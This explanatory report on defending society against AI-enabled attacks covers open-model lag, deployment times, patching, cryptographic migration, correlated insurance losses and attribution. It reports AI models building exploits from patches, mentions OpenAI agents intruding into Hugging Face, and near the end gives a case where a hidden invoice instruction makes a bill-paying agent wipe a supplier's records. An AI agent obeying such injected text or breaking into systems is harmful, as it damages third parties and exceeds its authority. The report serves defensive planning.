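| Source | What it measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, mid-2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, average since January | 4 months |
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | General ability, best open model | 93 days |
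| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | General ability, best American open model | 177 days |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |

The lag is longer on private benchmarks, perhaps because developers can tune a model to questions they have seen. It can also disappear on a single test. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the Chinese company Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find security flaws, and the model beat two leading closed models on a benchmark of known vulnerabilities. Z.ai then chose to extend the warning time, though only by two weeks, by holding back the parameters while it strengthened its safeguards.

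AISI found that open models' lag behind closed models in hacking, which was between 6 and 10 months through most of 2025, had since shrunk. It cautions that its estimate does not predict when open models will match the unusually large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. A capability may also be cheaper to use once it spreads. One long simulated attack cost AISI about $85 with the closed models and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although that open model did not get as far.

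All these estimates count from the closed model's release to customers. Raschka notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier in private, so a defender with access to unreleased models has more time than the table shows. A planner without such access could assume six months and check whether the decision changes at three or ten months.

### Months unprotected

The deployment test compares this warning with the time a defence needs to reach the coverage at which it works:

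*U* = max(0, *D* − *W* − *S*)

Here *U* is the number of months society is unprotected after the capability spreads, *D* is the deployment time, *W* is the warning time and *S* is the head start. A defence that is ready early still has *U* = 0, because being ready before the attacks begin prevents no extra harm.

Suppose that a capability will spread in 9 months and nobody has a head start. A weak defence stops 30 per cent of the harm and takes 6 months to deploy, so it is ready in time. A strong defence stops 80 per cent but takes 60 months, which leaves 51 months unprotected. If the harm is the same every month, each defence prevents the following amount, measured in months' worth of harm.

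| Months since the capability spread | Weak defence | Strong defence |
|---|---|---|
| 36 | 10.8 | 0 |
| 60 | 18.0 | 7.2 |
| 82 | 24.6 | 24.8 |
| 120 | 36.0 | 55.2 |

The strong defence overtakes the weak one when 0.3*T* = 0.8(*T* − 51), which gives *T* = 81.6 months. A foundation that judges its grants after three years should choose the weak defence, and a government planning for the next decade should choose the strong one. They can agree on every fact about the two defences and still rank them differently, so a ranking is incomplete without its planning horizon.

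The horizon matters much more here than the uncertainty about open-weight models. The strong defence overtakes the other after about 89 months if there are three months' warning instead of nine, and after 80 if there are ten. The assumption of constant harm matters more. If harm grows, the later months count for more and the strong defence overtakes sooner. But if attackers find a way round both defences after 60 months, the strong one never catches up, because it has worked for only nine of those months.

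A funder who can afford both defences may want the weak one only until the strong one is in place. If each stops its usual share of whatever the other lets through, keeping the weak defence alongside the strong one raises the share of harm stopped only from 80 to 86 per cent, and the funder could reasonably stop paying for it.

### Email authentication and software updates

Real deployments can take even longer than 60 months. An email's sender address is easy to forge, so in January 2012 a group including Google, Microsoft, PayPal and Yahoo published a standard called DMARC. The owner of a domain, such as a bank's web address, publishes an instruction for how receiving mail servers should handle messages that fail a check on their origin: deliver them anyway, treat them as spam or reject them. Only the last two protect the recipient.

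Twelve years later, in February 2024, Google and Yahoo began to require bulk senders to publish an instruction for handling forged messages, but they still accepted an instruction to deliver them. Most domains were not yet enforcing the check. One reason is that a company can't safely enforce it until it has found every outside service that sends mail in its name, such as its payroll and newsletter providers. If it misses one, receiving servers may reject legitimate mail such as payslips. If a rollout this slow began with nine months' warning of a threat, it would leave systems unprotected for more than 11 years after the threat arrived.

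The same standard spread much faster where an authority could require it. In October 2017 the US Department of Homeland Security gave federal civilian agencies one year to reject forged mail, and most of their domains complied by the deadline. Deployment time therefore depends on which organisations a funder or government can reach, as well as on the technology. An estimate based on agencies under orders would be far too optimistic for a voluntary programme among small firms.

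Small firms are also slow to install software updates. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) describes "trailing-edge organizations" that run old software, employ too few security staff and tend to spend more on security only after an attack. It cites a UK government survey in which 32 per cent of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks, and 40 per cent had adopted two-factor authentication. Murphy and Stone think this neglect was partly rational while attackers had little reason to attack such firms. The small firm with the £2,000 customer list is in this position.

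An update can also help attackers, because comparing the old and new code shows them where the flaw was. Working out how to exploit it used to take scarce expertise. Anthropic gave 18 recent Firefox patches to Mythos Preview, which built working exploits for eight of them on its own. Given 21 patches to the core of Windows, it produced eight complete attacks that let an ordinary user take full control of the machine.

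The formula applies to each update, with days in place of months. Suppose a hospital installs each update 60 days after its release. If attackers need 45 days to build an exploit, the hospital is exposed for 15 days. If they need only one day, it is exposed for 59 days, even though it still installs updates after 60 days.

Even users who install every update immediately can be exposed. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox fixes into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each, when the fixes were public but had not yet reached users. Mozilla normally keeps detailed bug reports private for several months to protect people who update late, but a model that can work from the fix does not need those reports. Funding the search for flaws will therefore do little for the hospital unless somebody also pays to install the fixes.

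### Replacing a weakened algorithm

Cryptographic keys did well on robustness to agents, provided nobody found a weakness in the mathematics and users replaced the algorithm quickly enough. In 2026 AI systems began to test that condition. RSA, a common method of encryption and digital signature, relies on the difficulty of splitting a very large number into its prime factors, and a longer number makes the key stronger. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the agents, working with cryptographers, found cheaper ways to forge signatures with 1024-bit keys and to factor the keys themselves. Keys of 2048 bits or more remain secure.

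Public factoring records are also getting close to 1024 bits. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) describes how an Anthropic researcher used Claude and idle graphics processors to factor an 896-bit number.

The defence against the attacks on 1024-bit keys was to use longer keys, which were already available. NIST had told US agencies to stop signing with 1024-bit keys after 2013, so an organisation that still relied on them in 2026 had about 13 years' notice. The main browsers took a similar time to stop accepting website certificates based on SHA-1, an old algorithm that produces the short fingerprints used in signatures. Researchers published a theoretical attack on it in 2005, and the browsers stopped accepting those certificates in 2017.

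Replacement takes so long partly because the protection comes only at the last step. An organisation must find every place where it uses the old algorithm, install software that supports the new one, issue new keys, and finally stop accepting the old ones. Until then, an attacker who can forge an old signature can still use it, even if every honest user has switched. If the organisation misses one machine, everyone who deals with that machine may have to keep using the old keys.

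A more urgent case followed in December, when Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies see no immediate threat to the public, and the weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, the newer algorithms that should also resist quantum computers. Both companies now plan to finish their own migration in the first half of 2027 instead of "several years out". That gives them less than seven months, so they evidently believe that a rich company that controls its own systems can replace an algorithm much faster than the internet as a whole ever has.

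Other owners have less control. *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports a warning from the US National Security Agency (NSA) that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later. The agency also says that adversaries are already collecting encrypted communications, which affects secrecy more than authentication. Replacing a key in time is enough to prevent forged logins, because they work only while somebody still accepts the old key. But an attacker can keep a recorded message until they are able to read it, and replacing the key later does not protect that message.

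The new algorithms may need replacing too. *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* (Birch, 2026) describes HAWK, a signature scheme that NIST was evaluating as a post-quantum standard. It had survived two years of expert review when Mythos Preview, working largely alone for about 60 hours, found a weakness that roughly halved its effective key strength. In the smallest test version, the number of operations needed to recover a secret key fell from about 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of 67 million. HAWK's designers confirmed the result and withdrew the scheme.

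A government that had rushed to install HAWK everywhere would have done well on speed of deployment but then had to deploy a replacement. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, concludes that readiness is now measured more by agility, the ability to change algorithms, than by faith in any one algorithm. A buyer can test agility before signing a contract by asking the supplier to replace the algorithm on one device and timing how long it takes.

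### How quickly each defence can change

The other defences also differ in how quickly someone can revise them. The times below are rough orders of magnitude.

| What needs revising | Who can revise it | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| The duties of security staff | The employer | Days, plus any training |
| A login rule on a bank's own servers | The bank | Days or weeks |
| The terms of an insurance policy | The insurer, usually at renewal | Up to a year |
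| A liability statute | The legislature | Several years |
| An algorithm fixed in equipment | The maker and every owner | Years, or never |

If attackers change their methods every six months, staff who need one month to retrain are out of date for a sixth of the time. An insurer that revises its terms once a year stays current for about three months on average before the methods change again, so its terms are out of date for about three-quarters of the time. This assumes the insurer knows what to write at each renewal, which is optimistic because it has little data on AI losses.

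A statute that describes particular methods would almost never be current. For example, the European Union's product liability rules dated from 1985 until a recent directive replaced them and made clear that the rules cover software. The European Commission proposed the directive in September 2022, and the final version gave member states until December 2026 to put it into national law.

Legislators can write a law that needs fewer revisions by imposing a duty to take reasonable care. A statute that requires firms to use text-message codes at login goes out of date when criminals learn to intercept the codes. Under a duty of reasonable care, a court can ask what a careful firm would have done at the time, though firms may wait years for a ruling on what counts as reasonable. Insurers can similarly require policyholders to install every critical update within two weeks, which covers new updates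 without any change to the contract.

Staff duties are the easiest to revise if an organisation has enough staff. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports a complaint by a critic of open releases that a ransomware crew can change tactics in a week but a hospital cannot. Even if managers could change the job description quickly, a hospital with one overworked technician may have nobody free to learn the new tactic. OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba, in *Resilience in the age of AI*, expects organisations with fewer resources to find it much harder to deploy defences quickly enough.

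### Starting slow defences first

Someone might object that the deployment test gets the order backwards. If a strong defence takes five years, that is a reason to start it today, whereas a quick defence can wait. The NSA makes a similar case for haste, saying that delay exposes sensitive information, increases costs and disrupts critical systems (gHale, *Push to Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, 2026).

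The worked example supports this as advice about which defence to start first. The weak defence takes six months and has nine months' warning, so its funder can wait three months without loss. Each month of delay to the strong defence allows 80 per cent of a month's harm that it would have prevented, provided the planning horizon includes the months when it works. A funder who intends to pay for both should start the strong one first.

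A funder who can afford only one defence should not necessarily choose the slower, stronger one. Over 36 months, it beats the weaker one only if work on it begins more than 28.5 months before the capability appears even in a restricted model. Starting that early requires a good forecast and a funder willing to act on it.

Slow deployment is also no evidence that a defence is strong. Email authentication took more than a decade to spread, and it still does not stop a criminal who registers a domain that looks like a bank's. A defence may be slow to deploy because it is thorough, or only because nobody has the authority to require it. In the second case, a law with a deadline may help more than extra funding.

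The objection is strongest for the early steps of a slow defence, which are often cheap and remain useful if the plan changes. An inventory of every system that uses RSA is useful whichever algorithm replaces RSA. A purchasing rule that requires replaceable cryptographic algorithms costs little in 2026. Without one, a water company could buy control equipment with a 15-year life and be unable to change the equipment's cryptography until 2041.

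## Robustness to attacks across many domains

One general-purpose model can assist many kinds of attack, which may now include biological ones. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. A bank's fraud protection does not defend against such weapons. Organisations that use the same model are also exposed to the same flaws.

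The test has two parts, and a defence can pass one but fail the other. The first is breadth, the range of attacks against which the defence works. The second is robustness to correlated loss, which means that the defence still works when many victims need it at once, or when something they all rely on fails.

| Defence | Breadth | Correlated loss |
|---|---|---|
| Device-bound key | Narrow: protects logins only | Mostly holds: a thief who takes one device gets into one person's accounts |
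| Liability | Broad: courts can award damages for most kinds of harm | Weak: a firm that harms thousands of people may go bankrupt before it pays them |
| Insurance | Broad in principle, but exclusions narrow it | Weak: the insurer may not be able to pay all the claims at once |
| Defensive staffing | Broad within computing, no help with a disease outbreak | Holds if each organisation has its own team, weak if hundreds share one |

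The device-bound key would also fail the second half if someone broke the algorithm that all the devices use. Insurance needs the closest examination, because insurers depend on losses not happening at the same time.

### How pooling works, and when it stops working

An insurer can't predict which customers will have losses. With enough customers it can predict the average loss quite accurately, provided the losses are unrelated. The spread of that average around its expected value is

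standard deviation of the average loss = *σ* √(1/*N* + (1 − 1/*N*)*ρ*)

where *N* is the number of policies, *σ* is the standard deviation of the loss on one policy, and *ρ* is the correlation between the losses on any two policies. To derive it, add *N* variances of *σ*² to *N*(*N* − 1) covariances of *ρσ*², divide by *N*² and take the square root. As *N* grows, 1/*N* shrinks towards zero but *ρ* stays where it is, so the result never falls below *σ*√*ρ*.

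| Number of policies | *ρ* = 0 | *ρ* = 0.01 | *ρ* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.100*σ* | 0.141*σ* | 0.330*σ* |
| 10,000 | 0.010*σ* | 0.100*σ* | 0.316*σ* |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001*σ* | 0.100*σ* | 0.316*σ* |

With 10,000 policies, the standard deviation of the average loss per policy is 0.01*σ* if the losses are unrelated and about 0.32*σ* if the correlation is 0.1. In the second case, adding another 990,000 policies makes almost no difference.

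Suppose each customer has a 1 per cent chance each year of losing £1 million. The expected loss per customer is £10,000, with a standard deviation of about £99,500. The insurer holds enough capital to cover total losses two standard deviations above the average, and its investors want a 10 per cent return on that capital. With 10,000 unrelated policies, paying that return adds about £200 to each premium. With a correlation of 0.1 between policies, it adds about £6,300, so the premium rises from £10,200 to £16,300 before expenses. Customers might still pay that, so correlated losses do not by themselves make a risk uninsurable.

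But two standard deviations may be far too little. A correlation of 0.1 can come from a single event that happens about once in 1,000 years and hits all 10,000 customers, if about 0.9 per cent of them have unrelated losses in all the other years. When the event comes, the insurer owes £10 billion and has about £800 million in capital and premiums. European capital rules are designed to cover a one-in-200-year loss, so they would not make the insurer prepare for this event. The insurer could pay every claim for decades and then fail in the year when all its customers needed it.

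An insurer might try to lower *ρ* by selling to firms that use different AI providers. If three providers have equal shares of the customers, and losses have a correlation of 0.3 between customers of the same provider and zero between customers of different ones, the average correlation is 0.1. Spreading the customers evenly over ten providers reduces it to 0.03, which cuts the standard deviation by 45 per cent. If the correlation between customers of different providers is 0.05 instead of zero, the same change cuts the standard deviation by only 25 per cent.

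The less favourable case may be the realistic one. *Switching AI providers does not make clients' risks independent* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that researchers at the insurer Zurich and the University of St. Gallen warn that losses can spread even where the providers differ. One reason is that different models can run on the same cloud services and chips. Insurance Business' *Insurers cannot price what they cannot evaluate, Gallagher Re warns* reports the reinsurance broker's concern that developers may also be making their models more alike by training them to do well on the same tests.

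### How large a shared loss could be

There are few published estimates of what an AI catastrophe would cost. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a San Francisco firm that insures AI agents, puts the direct damage at around $100 billion, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks*. AIUC thinks the wider cost could reach trillions if insurers withdrew cover, businesses became wary of AI and investors left the industry. Insurance Business gives industry estimates of $5 billion to $15 billion for an outage at a major technology provider in November 2025. The outage is better evidence that shared providers cause shared losses, because the $100 billion estimate depends on a hypothetical scenario.

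In *AI Catastrophe Risk*, Laux, Anderson and Tenenbaum sort possible AI-related events into six families for CyberCube, a company that models cyber risk for insurers. Four concern an AI system's own design or behaviour: its design breaks the law, its output is wrong, it makes a bad decision, or it causes physical harm. The other two are attacks that use or exploit AI, and failures in the technology that AI systems share. They do not estimate the cost of any of these events, but their framework is still useful for checking breadth because it shows an insurer which of its policies each event would affect.

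The insurance cover available is small compared with these figures. Allen (2026) reports in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a paper for the Washington think tank CSIS, that specialist AI policies pay at most $25 million to $50 million per customer. Covering $100 billion would take 2,000 policies paying $50 million each. OpenAI reportedly had cover of up to $300 million for AI risks. Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that Anthropic told prospective investors a catastrophic incident could exceed what insurers can cover.

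### Exclusions and new policies

Most business insurance policies were written before generative AI and don't mention it. An insurer may therefore have to pay for an AI loss that nobody considered when setting the premium, which insurers call silent cover. A July 2026 report from AIUC, which Allen cites, estimates that over 90 per cent of insurers' exposure to AI agents comes from silent cover. It protects customers against a wider range of losses than they have paid for, but insurers have not measured the correlated losses it exposes them to.

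Many insurers have responded by excluding AI from their policies. The Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, issued exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. They define generative AI as any machine-learning system that can create content or responses, including text, images and code (Big "I", *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*). According to the law firm Fenwick, the wider exclusion removes cover for bodily injury and property damage as well as personal and advertising injury, a category that includes defamation. The narrower one, Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), removes cover only for personal and advertising injury. If a gym's chatbot recommends an exercise that injures a member, the gym may still have cover under the narrower exclusion but not under the wider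 one.

Allen describes a broader exclusion, proposed by the insurer W.R. Berkley, for any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. A customer could lose cover because the person suing mentioned AI, even wrongly. More than 60 American insurers applied to use AI exclusions in 2026, and state regulators have approved over 80 per cent of such requests. Insurers do not always use the exclusions once approved; AIG, for example, obtained the option but said it had no current plans to exercise it. John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned that broad exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

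An exclusion protects the insurer's pool by narrowing what the policy covers. Customers who used to share the correlated loss through the insurer now each bear their own part of it.

Even without a new exclusion, a firm may have less cover than it expects. Insurance Business' *OpenAI's rogue AI agents expose a gap in cyber coverage* explains that standard cyber policies commonly pay when a criminal uses AI to attack the policyholder, but typically do not address harm the policyholder's own AI does to others. If a hospital's scheduling agent breaks into a supplier's system, the supplier may be insured while the hospital is not. Many cyber policies also exclude state-backed attacks.

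The Geneva Association, an insurance industry think tank, compared 14 kinds of AI risk with eight lines of business insurance. Of the 112 combinations, it marked 13 as available, nine as limited and 90 as excluded. Many of the exclusions have nothing to do with AI. A workplace discrimination policy, for example, is not meant to pay for a patent dispute. Allen therefore goes too far in treating the results as a record of where insurers have withdrawn cover. The count does show that a firm that wants broad protection has to combine several policies and check for gaps between them.

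A few insurers now sell cover specifically for AI. Munich Re's policy, on sale since 2018, pays when a system's accuracy falls below an agreed target. Armilla covers hallucinations (false output that the system presents as fact) and poor performance, up to $25 million, and AIUC offers up to $50 million. CFC added explicit AI cover to seven of its product lines in June 2026. An addition to AXA XL's cyber policy covers firms that develop or deploy their own generative models, but not firms that use an outside service such as ChatGPT, as most small businesses do.

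Some of these policies come with safety checks. Munich Re evaluated a mortgage-screening tool before insuring its performance, and Beazley's underwriters ask customers structured questions about how they govern AI. Fortune (2025) reports that AIUC wants to sell insurance, audits and certification together, based on its own safety framework, AIUC-1. This combination is similar to the original business of the Hartford boiler insurers.

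### Will insurers act as safety regulators?

Supporters of AI insurance hope it will prevent harm as well as pay for it. In one precedent, American car insurers founded an institute in 1959 whose crash-test ratings have influenced car design. According to the research institute LawAI, insurers have an incentive to reduce risk because it lets them win customers with cheaper premiums, and because they keep the savings from any accidents they prevent after selling the policies.

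The difficulty is moral hazard, the tendency of people to take less care once someone else bears the loss. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, therefore asks for more than examples of helpful insurers. Insurance reduces harm only if insurers' efforts to prevent losses outweigh the carelessness that their cover encourages. For that to happen, three things need to be true:

- Insurers can price the risk, so a safer firm pays less.
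- Insurers can observe precautions, so a firm cannot get the discount by merely promising to be careful.
- Insurers face real claims, so they gain by preventing them.

Insurance is difficult to price because past losses vary so much. Allen lists 812 Canadian dollars for a false promise by Air Canada's chatbot, $25 million for a deepfake fraud against the engineering firm Arup, and $1.5 billion for Anthropic's copyright settlement. The average of these losses would be almost useless to an underwriter. Gallagher Re adds that insurers cannot examine models whose developers restrict access, and that leading models now score so highly on public tests that the scores no longer distinguish between them.

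This objection is weaker for a product with one measurable job. Munich Re can test how often a mortgage-screening tool makes mistakes and set a price accordingly. Insurers can also encourage safety without an exact price by giving the safer of two firms a discount, as long as they rank the firms correctly. But ranking is hard when one firm's agent writes code, another's negotiates with suppliers, and each may do something different next month.

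Observation has a similar problem. According to Laux and colleagues, an insurer scanning from outside can tell that a company uses Claude but cannot easily find out what for. A questionnaire covers only the day it is answered, and even an honest answer is likely to be wrong or incomplete. In a 2025 survey of 144 participants in the Lloyd's of London insurance market, respondents mostly gave opinions because they had little data on how their customers used AI. Laux and colleagues expect insurers to need more frequent observation, with the customer's consent. Car insurers already monitor customers this way, with devices that record how a person drives.

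Better observation would not help if the policyholder cannot fix the fault. A hospital's insurer can require the hospital to restrict what an agent may do, but it cannot make OpenAI retrain the model. OpenAI's standard business terms limit what it owes a customer to the fees from the previous 12 months, except for intellectual property claims, and it has less reason to retrain the model when most of the loss falls on the hospital.

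Allen cites a count showing that the cumulative number of American lawsuits over generative AI rose by 978 per cent between 2021 and 2025. Yet the cyber insurer Resilience found that none of its losses in the first half of 2026 came from AI-specific attacks, such as hidden instructions to an agent. Risk & Insurance's *Human Error, Not AI Agents, Is Driving Cyber Losses* (2026) reports that 85.3 per cent of those losses began when a person believed a fraudulent voice, message or request. AI may still have contributed, because criminals may have used it to produce the voices and messages. The insurer Allianz says that confirmed AI claims understate the exposure because losses fall under ordinary policies (Rosanes, 2026, *AI losses are hiding inside existing policies, Allianz Commercial warns*). Insurers have no particular reason to demand safer AI if they don't know that AI caused a loss, or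 if they have excluded AI from their policies and so won't pay for the accidents.

The nearest precedent is cyber insurance, and people disagree about whether it improved security. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, published by the OECD's AI observatory, cites insurers' long questionnaires and lower premiums for firms with good safeguards, and concludes that the requirements improved security across the industry. In a study that Allen summarises, Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff instead found that insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, asked little of customers, enforced their requirements unevenly, and may have financed the ransomware business by reimbursing ransoms. Their account deserves more weight, because insurers' questionnaires don't show whether customers became safer.

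Trout, who works for AIUC, thinks insurers could do better with catastrophic risks from the largest AI developers. Trout proposes a compulsory scheme in which a specialised insurer, ideally owned jointly by the developers, covers a few of them for disasters that ordinary policies exclude. With so few customers, the insurer could study each one closely, and it could not lose them to a laxer competitor. However, Trout does not expect such an insurer to appear without government intervention. The insurer would also concentrate losses instead of spreading them, so even if it prevented accidents well, it might still need public money after a large one.

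A funder who wants insurers to improve safety should therefore start by funding what insurers lack, such as audits that predict losses and shared records of AI incidents. Subsidising premiums now would mostly buy cover whose safety conditions nobody can check. Schwarcz and Wolff recommend compulsory, standardised incident reporting.

### Broad and narrow defences

The choice between broad and narrow defences is clearest in biology. Companies that make DNA to order can check each order against a list of dangerous pathogens and refuse any that match. This narrow defence can be very effective against anything on the list. Pathogen-agnostic measures, such as protective equipment and cleaner indoor air, work even when nobody knows which pathogen is coming. Zaremba says the OpenAI Foundation will prioritise these measures because AI could help attackers create a wide range of biological threats.

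Suppose screening stops 90 per cent of attacks with listed pathogens and none of the others, while air cleaning prevents 30 per cent of the harm from any airborne pathogen. If a share *x* of the expected harm comes from listed pathogens, screening prevents 0.9*x* of the total. It does better than air cleaning when *x* is above one-third. When *x* is one-half, screening prevents 45 per cent of the harm, air cleaning 30 per cent, and the two together 61.5 per cent.

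If AI helps attackers move away from the list, *x* falls and the case for the broad measure gets stronger. A funder who does not know *x* may also prefer a defence whose value does not depend on it. Cleaner air also reduces ordinary infections in years without an attack. But if experts are confident that most of the danger comes from a few known pathogens, screening is the better investment. Adding entries to the list is also much faster than installing ventilation in every school.

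How broad a defence is depends on which threats a funder has in mind. Clean air protects against many pathogens but not against fraud or intrusion. Offline backups protect against many causes of data loss, so a hospital can recover its records after ransomware, a fire, or a mistake by its own AI agent. None of the four inherited defences covers every threat, and a funder may get more breadth by buying one defence in each field than by continuing to look for a single defence that covers them all.

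### When many defenders use the same tool

General-purpose AI is itself a broad defensive tool. One model can review software, sort security alerts and examine suspicious emails, which is attractive to a hospital that can't afford a specialist for each job. But if thousands of hospitals choose the same model, an attack that defeats it at one hospital could work at the others.

A country could protect 1,000 hospitals in either of two ways. In the first, the hospitals use unrelated tools, each with a 5 per cent chance of failing in a given year, so about 50 hospitals suffer a serious breach each year. In the second, they all use one better tool with a 2 per cent chance of failing. The average falls to 20 hospitals a year, but all 1,000 are breached at once, roughly every 50 years. If the country's repair teams can help 80 hospitals at a time, they can nearly always cope with the first arrangement,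 but under the second, 920 hospitals would have to wait for help when the tool failed.

The shared tool has the lower average loss, so we would always choose it if we compared only averages. Whether it is better depends on how much more harm a breach does when no repair team is available and neighbouring hospitals can't take the patients.

This has already happened with conventional software. In July 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed millions of Windows computers, including some at hospitals and airlines, without any attacker being involved. A shared AI tool can also become unavailable for political reasons. Laux and colleagues describe how Anthropic's Fable 5 was on sale for three days in June 2026 before the US government forced its withdrawal, and returned on 1 July with new safeguards. A security team that had rebuilt its work around the model would have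 needed a substitute immediately.

Attackers also have more reason to study a tool that everyone uses. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026), by two researchers in the US Federal Reserve system, models a group of agents built on one foundation model. If finding a flaw takes the same effort however many people use the tool, but the reward grows with the number of users, popularity makes the tool a better target. In the paper's model, monitoring and detection cannot remove the shared risk, and the remedy is to reduce dependence on any single foundation model beforehand. The paper's numbers are only illustrative, so its model supports the direction of the effect but not its size.

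A second tool adds less protection if it runs on the same model as the first, because the two may miss the same attacks. If each tool misses 5 per cent of attacks and their misses are unrelated, both miss only 0.25 per cent of attacks. With a correlation of 0.5 between their misses, both miss about 2.6 per cent, roughly ten times as many. A buyer should therefore ask which model, cloud service and code libraries each product depends on, and test both products on the same attacks to see whether they miss the same ones.

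Suppliers can limit shared failures by sending each update to a small share of customers first. If CrowdStrike had done this with its faulty update, far fewer computers would have crashed. But staged releases also delay security fixes, leaving the remaining customers exposed while attackers study the fix to learn how to exploit the flaw. A hospital can partly avoid this trade-off by installing urgent fixes immediately on internet-facing systems and keeping a few essential machines on different software, so that a bad update cannot stop everything.

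## Dependence on knowing who attacked

This test covers how much defenders must find out about an attacker before a defence works, and how likely they are to find it out. The amount varies greatly between defences. Repairing a software flaw makes a hospital safer no matter who was about to exploit it, but the hospital cannot sue for damages until it has identified someone to sue.

| What defenders must establish | What they can then do |
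|---|---|
| Nothing about the attacker | Patch a flaw, restore a backup, refuse a login that lacks the right key |
| Which credential or account the attacker used | Revoke access, freeze the account |
| Which firm handled a step of the attack | Make that firm compensate the victim |
| Which person or company was responsible | Claim damages, impose a fine, send someone to prison |
| Which state was behind it | Impose sanctions, or refuse an insurance claim under a war exclusion |

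Authentication and defensive staffing depend little on knowing who attacked. A security team can restore a hospital's records without learning who encrypted them, and Hugging Face contained the July intrusion before anyone had traced it to OpenAI's models. Knowing the attacker still helps, because a group that has attacked other hospitals will probably use similar methods again.

Insurance for a policyholder's own losses also pays out even if the attacker is never identified, unless the policy excludes attacks by states. Liability depends most on knowing who attacked, but how much varies with whom the law makes liable, enough to change where liability ranks among the defences.

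### Technical attribution and legal proof

Investigators attribute an attack by comparing its traces with those of earlier attacks. They look at the servers it came from, the code it reused, the hours the attackers worked and the accounts that received the money. They can then judge who was responsible with some degree of confidence, which is enough to block a server or warn other potential victims. But a court needs a particular defendant and evidence that the defendant can challenge. A civil claim requires evidence that the defendant was more likely than not responsible, and a criminal trial requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. An intelligence agency may be sure who attacked but refuse to tell a court how it knows.

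Uncertainty also compounds with each step from the attack to a person. Suppose investigators are 90 per cent sure that a known group carried out an attack, and 60 per cent sure that, if so, a particular man directed it. They are then only 54 per cent sure that he is responsible, which barely meets the civil standard of proof and is far below the criminal one.

AI agents make some of these traces less useful. Coding style and working hours reflect human habits, so an agent that writes new tools for each victim and works all night leaves investigators less to compare. Attackers can also plant false traces. The malware that disrupted the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea contained code that imitated North Korean work, but the American and British governments later blamed Russian military intelligence.

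Attackers who use a commercial provider's model leave a new kind of trace in the provider's records. Anthropic could reconstruct the 2025 espionage campaign in detail because the attackers had used its service. A group that runs an open-weight model on its own machines leaves no such records.

### When the threat of punishment deters

The earlier formula for whether an attack pays included *qF*, the chance of capture multiplied by the cost of the punishment. For a financial penalty, *F* can't be more than the authorities are able to collect. If the attack is sure to succeed and costs nothing to carry out, the threat deters only when

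*q* × min(*F*, *A*) > *G*

where *F* is now the penalty a court orders, *A* is what the authorities can actually take from the attacker, and *G* is the gain.

If a thief owns £100,000 and would gain £10,000 from a theft, the threat of losing everything deters the theft only if the chance of being caught exceeds 10 per cent. At 2 per cent, the penalty would have to exceed £500,000, which the thief could not pay, so raising the maximum fine to £1 million would add no deterrence. Prison is the usual penalty for offenders without money, but it requires proof beyond reasonable doubt and, if the thief is abroad, a country willing to hand them over.

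Agents make this worse because they multiply the gain without adding to the thief's assets. If the thief uses them to commit 100 such thefts, the gain is £1 million. If each theft has a separate 2 per cent chance of leading to the thief, the chance that at least one does is 87 per cent, but the expected penalty is only about £87,000. Police who also recover all the stolen money whenever they catch the thief come much closer to deterring the scheme, but the thief still gains about £46,000 on average.

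Recovering stolen money therefore has a larger effect than raising fines. It can also begin with investigators knowing less about who attacked, since a bank can freeze an account without knowing who controls it.

### Who answers for an agent's acts

The law can attach liability to a firm that is easier to find than the attacker. There are three main forms:

- Fault liability, usually called negligence, requires the victim to prove that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm.
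- Strict liability applies even to a careful defendant. The law professor Gabriel Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, gives the examples of a neighbour's pet tiger and of rubble from someone's dynamite.
- Intermediary liability falls on a firm whose service the attacker used, such as the bank that received stolen money. It may be fault-based or strict.

An AI agent can't be a defendant. When Air Canada argued in effect that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own statements, the tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay. With OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, choosing a defendant would also be simple, since one company both developed and ran the models. The choice is harder when different parties develop the model, deploy it in a product and use the product.

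Suppose an accountancy firm rents a bill-paying agent from a software company, which built it on a large developer's model. A criminal sends an invoice with a hidden instruction, and the agent wipes a supplier's order records, costing the supplier £200,000. Nobody can find the criminal. The accountancy firm has £20,000, the software company has £100,000 and the developer can pay any amount.

| Who is liable | Supplier recovers | What that party could have done |
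|---|---|---|
| Accountancy firm (user) | £20,000 | Given the agent fewer permissions |
| Software company (deployer) | £100,000 | Added approval steps and filtered incoming text |
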